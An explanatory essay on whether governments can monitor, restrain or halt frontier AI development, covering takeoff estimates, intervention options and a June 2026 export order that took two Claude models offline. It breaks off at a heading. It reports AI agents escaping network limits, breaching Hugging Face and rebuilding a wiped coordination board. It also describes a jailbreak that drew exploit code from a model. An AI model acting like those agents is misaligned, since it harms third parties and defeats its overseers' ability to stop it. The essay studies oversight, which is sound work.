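# Democratic oversight of rapid AI development: can states still intervene, stop or steer?

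## What control over fast AI development means

Democratic oversight of AI development is the capacity of elected governments to limit, redirect or stop the work of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. This includes taking one system offline or slowing the whole field. A government can recall a faulty car fairly easily because the maker has a record of what it sold. An AI system is harder to recall because a few private companies hold the leading ones, anyone who obtains the underlying file can copy it, and the companies may have built something more capable by the time officials finish drafting the order.

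### Models, training and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and by extension the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer systems will surpass today's before long, so a rule that names a particular model soon covers one that is no longer at the frontier.

Building such a system and running it are separate activities. In training, a company passes enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusts it gradually until its output improves. This produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights. In inference, which means running the finished model, computers apply the weights to a user's question or task and produce a response. Both activities need compute, which means specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and the calculations those chips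 perform. A single training run for a frontier model can take three months or more.

The effect of an order to "stop" depends on which of these activities it covers. Stopping a training run prevents a new model from being made, while stopping inference switches off a model that people already use. If the order covers only the public service, the company can keep running the model internally. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough chips can also run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot withdraw such an open-weight model afterwards.

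Companies also run finished models to help build the next ones, so inference is part of development. A government that paused only large training runs would not stop that work.

### Takeoff and the speed of progress

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very fast, usually because AI does much of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the older phrase "intelligence explosion" for a takeoff that squeezes years of progress into months or less. It describes a loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, in effect enlarging a company's research staff, and the larger staff then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. Software improvements feed back almost at once, since a company can put a better model to work on research as soon as it has one. Better chips usually take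 years of manufacturing and construction.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Each improvement adds research labour, but the next improvement is harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this balance with a number, r, the returns to research effort, which applies once AI does all the research. If r is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it holds a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. They cite Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI to estimate central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

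Those conditions are hard to meet. A shortage of compute for experiments could hold the loop back, as could a few research tasks that AI cannot do. The estimates also rest on limited data and simplified models. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

Recursive self-improvement is the related idea of AI systems that help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. People use the term in a narrow and a broad sense. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI.

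In the broad sense, AI is already developing AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. In the narrow sense, which requires AI to do the work without people, this has not happened yet. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The definition would matter in a statute, because a rule triggered by the narrow one would take effect only after people had left the process.

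The best current measurement of the speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure they called uncertain, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. The gain came from models that Anthropic had not released.

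Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Even so, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

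Publicly available models are also improving fast at the skills that matter for AI research, and their abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One of METR's measures is the "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

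### Four abilities

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists who might control AI: the person who acts on a system's advice, lawmakers, a government that depends on the companies it regulates, the laboratories, their investors, the AI itself, or nobody. It defines control as the ability of a person or institution to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse the result. Whoever holds these abilities must also have something to lose by failing to use them. Audits and published warnings do not meet this standard, because a company can receive them and carry on.

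An incident at OpenAI illustrates how demanding the four abilities are. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Detection therefore took about two months, even though the company had full access to its own machines.

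Challenging a decision means making the person responsible answer an objection while the answer can still change what happens. In this case, the decision would have been whether to let the tests continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the ability to challenge a decision to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the line without fear of punishment.

Stopping the agents took more than one attempt. OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped the message board on which they coordinated, but the agents built another board within days of the tests restarting. Undoing what they had done was harder still, because they had obtained private information from Hugging Face, and closing the hole through which information leaked does not make it private again.

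Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that when nobody can undo a decision, control exists only if somebody can prevent or limit it beforehand. The clearest example in AI is publishing a model's weights. A government that cannot get the copies back has to act before the release or accept the consequences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues based their definition on the practices of older institutions, such as bank supervision, and aimed it mainly at people in and around the companies. They acknowledge that the theory behind it does not show that their proposed measures would work. A government is also in a weaker position than a company's own managers because, as an outsider, it usually relies on the company to report problems and on the company's engineers to fix them.

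### Technical and institutional control

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

The legal power to stop an AI model and the practical ability to do so can exist separately. A company might be able to shut down a model in minutes while no official can legally require it. A court with full legal authority might order the withdrawal of an open-weight model, but nobody could comply. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once weights are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside.

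The four institutional conditions can also fail separately. An official may have the authority to halt a training run but lack the information to justify it. An evaluator may have that information but depend on the company it is examining for continued access. Regulators may also not use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about it for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

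*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the authority to shut down an AI system but be unable to use it, because it has no acceptable way of running essential services without the system. A hospital network or tax office that had rebuilt its work around one AI model would be in that position. The paper also notes that control does not require a person to approve every action. Limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can replace much of that approval, provided that people can still constrain the system when conditions change.

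Time affects all the other conditions. Information or an order is of little use if it arrives after a company has replaced the model it concerns. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by fixing in advance the price movement at which trading stops, so nobody has to decide in the middle of a panic.

### Company, state and democratic control

Discussions of whether "we" can control AI often don't specify who "we" are. Company control means that the people who run an AI company decide what to train, release and withdraw. Companies currently make most decisions about frontier AI, including how much outsiders may see. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access much like an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation, but Mother Jones reported that such access still depends on company policy. Microsoft's AI division opened a draft code of conduct for its models to six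 weeks of public comment in September 2026, but Microsoft kept control of the final text.

A company's leaders can also slow only their own company, not its rivals. In the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow the pace at which it improves frontier models, and the heads of several rival laboratories voiced support. But a company that paused alone would risk falling behind while the rest continued.

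State control means that public officials can make a company act even if its managers disagree, as with the June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline. Unlike company control, it can apply to competing companies, though generally only within one country's borders.

Democratic control is narrower than state control. It means control by public officials who act under law, answer to voters, and are subject to checks by legislatures and courts. A president who could switch off any AI system by secret instruction, with no statutory authority and no court able to review the instruction, would have a great deal of state control but very little democratic control. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. They also expect that automating important state functions could reduce the number of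 people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize or consolidate power.

An elected government has no democratic control over a company if it cannot make that company comply, however careful its procedures. The question of democratic control also applies to a state's own use of AI. Military and intelligence programmes are among the least likely to have a public record, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach conditions to the funding for these programmes.

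An elected government that wants to be able to intervene therefore needs a range of measures between letting development run at full speed and stopping it entirely, and it can learn from the one time an order took leading models offline. It has to be able to see what goes on inside the companies. It also needs the legal power to give an order, the technical means to make it effective, and institutions that can act before the situation changes. How freely it can use any of these depends on how much the state relies on the companies. A country without a leading AI company needs some hold over companies abroad, often through agreements with other states. For the control to be democratic, legislatures, courts and voters must be able to restrain whoever gives the order.

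## The measures between full speed and a complete stop

Public argument about AI policy tends to settle on two options, leaving the companies alone or stopping them. *Radical Optionality*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk at Harvard, describes the two positions as "we don't know enough; do nothing" and "we know enough; regulate today". Each side fears an irreversible mistake. People who expect a catastrophe see little value in a partial measure that might fail, while people who fear overregulation expect the first rule to remain in force and lead to others.

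The popular phrase "kill switch" adds to the impression that AI is either on or off. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, objects that it makes stopping AI sound like an engineering job. A government also has to decide who may give the order, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop comes too late or should not have happened.

Between full speed and a complete stop, governments can act on one capability or one group of users. They can also acquire a power without using it.

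### The range of measures

The table below runs roughly from the measures that cost a company least to those that cost it most.

| Measure | What the state must know | What the state must be able to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Which companies build frontier models, and what a useful report contains | Deadlines, and penalties for false or missing reports |
| Testing before release | That a new model exists, and which abilities would make it dangerous | Access for examiners, and a bar on release until they finish |
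| Release to vetted users | Who the users are and why they need the model | Identity checks, and security that keeps the weights from leaking |
| Blocking one capability | Which requests are dangerous, and how users get round the block | Working filters, with fresh tests after each change |
| Cutting a system's compute | How much compute the system uses, and where | Limits on the company or its cloud provider |
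| Returning to an earlier model | That the earlier version is safer and can do the work | Preservation of the old version, and a working changeover |
| Suspension | What evidence justifies it, and what would justify ending it | Loss of access by every route, including use inside the company |
| Shutdown | Where every copy runs, and what depends on it | An end to every running copy, and control of the weights |
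| Halt on training | Where the large groups of AI chips are, and what they are computing | Limits on all developers, at home and abroad |

Testing before release restrains a company only if the company has to wait for the result. The US executive order on frontier AI, signed in June 2026, expressly does not authorise such a requirement. When the government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT 5.6 model that summer, the company complied under protest. According to Perez, the government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

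In June 2026 Anthropic combined vetted access with capability blocks by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which automated filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Within days the government cited a demonstrated way around the filters. A regulator that orders a block like this therefore needs people who can try to break it, and they need to keep testing it after the company says it has fixed the problem.

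The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security respond to a serious AI incident with an order proportionate to the danger. The options include shutting a system down, but also slowing its responses, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or suspending it. The company might also have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order because the government would have no switch of its own. Officials would then check compliance through audits, operating data or site inspections. The listed steps apply to existing systems and do not include stopping the training of a new one.

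Returning to an earlier model keeps a service running, so users may barely notice the change. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), mentions this step along with full removal from the market and pausing development "when necessary". The evaluation faulted the company for not specifying what would trigger a pause. Without a stated trigger, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken its promise.

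When a state suspends an AI system rather than shutting it down, it expects the system to come back, so somebody has to set the conditions for its return. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez examined from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when it may resume. Either measure can also hurt bystanders. An executive at the security firm Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that businesses could find their workflows disrupted overnight, and another security executive expected smaller companies to be the most exposed.

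The obstacle to stopping an AI system varies with the kind of harm. Perez used two language models to code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was feasible but never came, the gap was mostly in legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. A new statute would therefore help much less with physical harms and AI agents than with the other kinds.

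A halt on training applies to every developer and to systems that do not exist yet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out one design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and let other states check that they had done so. People could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

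Milder measures can be harder to carry out. A company can withdraw a model from everyone with a single decision, but to withdraw it from one group it must know who each user is. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access after an order about foreign nationals. Governments that want narrow powers have to make sure companies build the means to apply them.

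### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) separate the capacity to regulate from the decision to use it. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend very large sums on becoming able to regulate well later. "Optionality" here means that a government keeps the ability to choose among several responses.

Their case rests on four assumptions:

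1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what they will risk, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
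4. Building the institutions to provide that oversight will take years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption is the reason for the urgency, but it also creates a problem for the strategy. In an AI takeoff, the time between a clear warning and a dangerous system could be shorter than the time a legislature needs to respond.

Winter and Bullock use nuclear technology to argue against leaving AI to the market. Many people now think governments overregulated nuclear power, but hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI gains comparable military importance, the state will eventually step in, and it will likely do so clumsily if it is unprepared.

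Winter and Bullock are equally critical of strict precaution, which would require a developer to prove a system safe before building it, because it ignores the harm the rule itself might do. Some scholars reply that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. They also doubt that officials can write good rules by predicting the technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio taping mostly obsolete almost at once.

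Winter and Bullock's policy list starts with measures for gathering and sharing information. Transparency rules require companies to publish material, and reporting rules require them to send more sensitive material to a government office. Winter and Bullock estimate that one abandoned US reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Independent auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They would also protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and set up secure channels for sharing information within and between governments.

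Other items are meant to help officials act on what they learn. Governments would fund model evaluations, set security standards to prevent theft of model weights and research secrets, and hire more experts than they currently need. The US Congress would not override state AI laws until it had a federal rule to replace them. Agencies would define which models count as frontier models, instead of legislators fixing the definition in statute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent under $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system. The House bill starts with a similar $100 million threshold but would have the Secretary update its definitions every year.

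Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because they fear a government could use them against its opponents. Their programme would therefore leave officials well informed but give them little new authority to suspend or stop anything. They do recommend one device that could narrow this gap, a conditional rule that a legislature passes now but that takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs. In a later restatement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) accepted that it would not go far enough for people confident that strict regulation is worth its drawbacks, but argued that even they should prefer it to the present situation.

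### The case for preparing a halt

MIRI's governance team starts from a similar concern with preparation but reaches a much more restrictive conclusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide, and later use them for a moratorium that might last decades. In a "US National Project", the US government races to build superhuman AI and control its development everywhere. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with companies making most decisions. Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival powers hold AI back by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers:

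| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They prefer a halt because they think nobody knows how to give a superhuman system safe goals, or how to inspect the goals it has. Solving these problems could take decades, and a race leaves no time for that. In their view, a national project would have to keep its lead, avoid war and solve the safety problem in a hurry. Under the light-touch approach, companies race each other and rivals steal their models. Mutual sabotage works only while each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them in time.

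The ratings are the team's own judgements of what each scenario would be like if it came about. They do not cover how hard a halt would be to achieve. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately among its drawbacks, so the table cannot show whether attempting a halt is the best choice. The low rating for war also depends on broad agreement. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett accepts that enforcing restraint might in extreme cases require military force against a country that refused.

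Barnett and Scher disagree with Winter and Bullock mainly about what kind of technology AI is. Winter and Bullock start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Barnett and Scher expect the default result of superhuman AI to be the loss of human control and probably extinction, though they mostly refer readers to earlier work for this premise. Anyone who thinks that outcome unlikely will give more weight to the benefits a halt would delay.

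Both camps nonetheless want the capacity to halt AI development built before a halt is attempted. Barnett and Scher concede that political support for a halt is lacking, and mainly ask that humanity preserve the option. MIRI's *Summary* likewise recommends building the off switch first if a halt is not yet feasible, but insists that only a global halt would be a sufficient response.

### Whether a middle path exists

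In 2023, some writers on AI risk suggested that there might be no workable option between a race and a ban. Humanity might have only three real choices: build human-level AI almost as fast as possible and hope that safety methods work the first time, build it expecting that it will replace people, or never build it. They pointed out that regulation often restricts harmless everyday uses and leaves the most dangerous research alone, and that even a well-aimed restriction would come under growing strain as training stronger systems became easier and more tempting. They still argued for better-targeted rules.

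Others who take the danger seriously reply that many partial measures each lower the risk a little, and that governments should pursue most of them at once. The two sides disagree about how large the risk is and how much caution can reduce it. If any superhuman system built with present methods would almost certainly be fatal, a six-month delay achieves little unless people use it to agree on a halt. But if the chance of disaster is closer to one in twenty and depends on how carefully companies proceed, six more months of testing and safety work could reduce it directly.

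Restricted release, filters on particular capabilities, a delay at the government's request and a staged return to service were all used in 2026, so intermediate measures are possible for a finished system. The pessimists' argument was about training, however, and none of these measures slowed the training of the next model.

Advocates of a halt would also let some AI activity continue. Barnett's design permits the use of existing models, and MIRI expects narrow AI systems for biology and medicine to continue during a long moratorium. The remaining dispute is whether general-purpose AI can keep improving at a slower, supervised pace. The pacing proposals that company leaders backed in September 2026 are based on the assumption that it can.

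Winter and Bullock also argue that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance in the near future, so even its supporters should back modest preparation now. However, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which half of US adults said development should be paused. They also find that lawmakers' kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would decide, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

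### Whether steering and halting need the same infrastructure

Barnett argues that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI is "largely the same" as for halting it. A state that wants companies to train more slowly, use certain safety techniques or treat some research with extra care has to be able to monitor training within its borders. Sustained restraint also requires checks on other countries, since a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. If so, supporters of slowing AI and supporters of halting it could back the same infrastructure and argue later about how to use it.

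The claim is strongest for a speed limit on training. A cap on the size of training runs and a ban on large runs differ only in how much training they permit. To enforce either, a government has to find the chips, distinguish training from inference and detect cheating.

Steering AI development can require more knowledge than banning it. Inspectors enforcing a ban need to establish that no large training run is under way, but if a safety technique is required, they need access to a company's engineers and records to find out what it is doing inside a permitted run.

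Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A fixed compute threshold soon stops catching dangerous models, so Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need limits on research as well. A shorter pause could work without them. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the United States might even pause alone for a short time if it were confident that other countries' systems posed no threat yet.

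The claim does not cover most of the measures in the first table. Officials can order a company to block a capability or suspend a service without knowing where the world's chips are. Barnett similarly excludes legal liability and reporting rules because they require much less assurance. Measures that restrict training with high confidence therefore largely share the same infrastructure, but the full range of measures shares much less of it.

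Barnett, like Winter and Bullock, recommends reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Barnett also wants governments to locate existing AI chips, require location tracking on new ones, keep chip manufacturing in few places, and steer small buyers towards renting compute instead of owning chips. Winter and Bullock's list doesn't include these chip measures. A government that followed only their list could become very well informed while chips spread beyond its control, which is one of several ways it could lose the option of a halt. Barnett calls the early costs relatively small, but limits on who may buy chips would burden buyers and sellers far more than occasional reporting.

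### When the capacity is worth building

A simple calculation shows what the case for preparation depends on. **The numbers in this example are invented and estimate nothing.** Suppose a government should build a capacity to restrain AI if

p × q × L > C + M

where p is the chance that restraint will be needed, q the chance that the capacity works when needed, and L the loss it would avoid. C is the cost of building it and M the expected harm from misuse, meaning the chance of misuse multiplied by the damage.

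If p = 5%, q = 50%, L = 1,000 and C = 1, in any unit of value, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25. With no misuse, the cost is 1. If expected misuse is 10, the total cost is 11 and building is still worthwhile. At 24, the total cost equals the benefit. At 30, the total cost is 31 and the government should not build.

The chance of abuse needed to reach the tipping point of 24 depends on how much damage the abuse would do. If an abusive government could do as much damage as the disaster itself (1,000), a 2.4% chance would be enough. If the damage were 100, the chance would have to be 24%.

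In a related argument about spending, Winter and Bullock write that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost many times over. That reasoning works well for C, which stays tiny beside L. But M can grow along with L, because a power strong enough to stop a dangerous industry is also strong enough to do serious damage in the wrong hands. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that such a power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". Thierer gave no figures, but a high enough M would defeat the case for the power whatever it cost to build.

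M should also include honest mistakes. In the example, restraint is unnecessary 95% of the time. If officials had a 10% chance of imposing it anyway in those cases, and each mistake lost 250 in benefits, the expected harm would be 0.95 × 0.10 × 250 = 23.75, almost the whole margin, even if no one acted in bad faith.

The value of q should include only the improvement over what officials could manage without preparation. If an improvised response would work 20% of the time, the capacity adds 30 percentage points instead of 50, the benefit falls to 15 and the tipping point to 14.

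A reporting duty offers little scope for abuse, so it passes easily even if it helps only a little. A standing power to shut down any model offers far more (a much larger M), which fits Winter and Bullock's decision to leave emergency powers off their list. Barnett and Scher accept that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and they rely on careful design and enforcement by several countries to reduce that risk.

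Safeguards can change the result even when they make the power slower or less reliable. Suppose the government facing an expected misuse of 30 adds court approval. This cuts expected misuse to 10 but lowers q from 50% to 40%, because some orders arrive too late. The benefit falls from 25 to 20 and the total cost from 31 to 11, so the capacity becomes worth building again.

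## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, none of the company's customers could use either model. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

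The episode is the clearest test yet of selective intervention, in which a government restricts one capability, use, group of users or model and leaves the rest running. The order applied to only two models, and Anthropic's others stayed available throughout. It also targeted only one group of users, but the two models went offline for everyone.

| Date | Government action | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
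|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Released to the public | Released to a small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign person | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Exemption for listed organisations | Still off | Cleared for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Back from 1 July | Open to approved organisations, with wider access under discussion |

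### From release to order

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company said that the government had also approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

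Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials decided to cut off access and President Trump signed off, according to a Wall Street Journal account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

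The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. Until further notice, the company would need a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, which included its own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but complied the same evening.

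The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, said that officials asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. But an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Amodei's conversations with officials came after they had announced that they would impose the controls. The government tried a milder measure and failed if Sacks is right, but Anthropic had little chance to offer one if the source is right.

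### The is-informed letter and its legal grounds

The United States usually controls exports through published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technologies and states which need a licence for which destinations. Before changing such a rule, an agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comments.

An "is-informed" letter avoids that delay. BIS tells one company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction, and the requirement binds the company immediately. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

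Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

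Neither ground fits the order neatly. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order applied worldwide, including to people in Canada. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of military use some factual basis, but call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires.

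### Why treating access as an export was new

Under a long-standing rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The standard example is showing a foreign engineer a controlled program's source code.

Someone who uses Claude receives nothing of that kind, only replies to prompts, while the model's weights stay on the servers. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. They add that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct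 from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule would have controlled weights, but the Trump administration dropped it.

One of the government's arguments rests on distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, giving access begins to resemble handing the model over. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

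Rozenshtein also offers the theory that an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as technology, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This would justify controls on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

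Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court ruled on that argument, so a future Commerce Secretary could claim the same authority again.

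### How an order about some users reached all of them

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it withdrew the models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

To tell who could use Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status, not just their location. The regulations define a "foreign person" as, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French student in Boston on a visa could not use the model, for example, but a French permanent resident in the same city could.

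Many requests also reach a model with nothing to identify the person who made them. Businesses build Claude into their own tools through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. An employee's question may pass through an internal search tool or an automated agent before Anthropic receives it. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig warn in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review) that businesses building on Claude might have to control access too. Even a company that knew all its direct customers could therefore have broken the order.

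The penalties also favored withdrawing the models from everyone. Anthropic risked prosecution if it served one foreign user by mistake, but the order did not punish it for cutting off Americans. Because there was no grace period, a full withdrawal was the only safe way to comply. Rozenshtein notes that controls on foreign staff could also bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

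Selective access became possible two weeks later, when Commerce exempted whole organisations. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the listed organisations' accounts without checking each user's nationality.

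Approving organisations one at a time suited Mythos 5, which had few users before the order. Officials could not have done this for Fable 5, the public model, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Fable 5 instead returned with a new filter that limited what it would do for any user.

### How serious the flaw was

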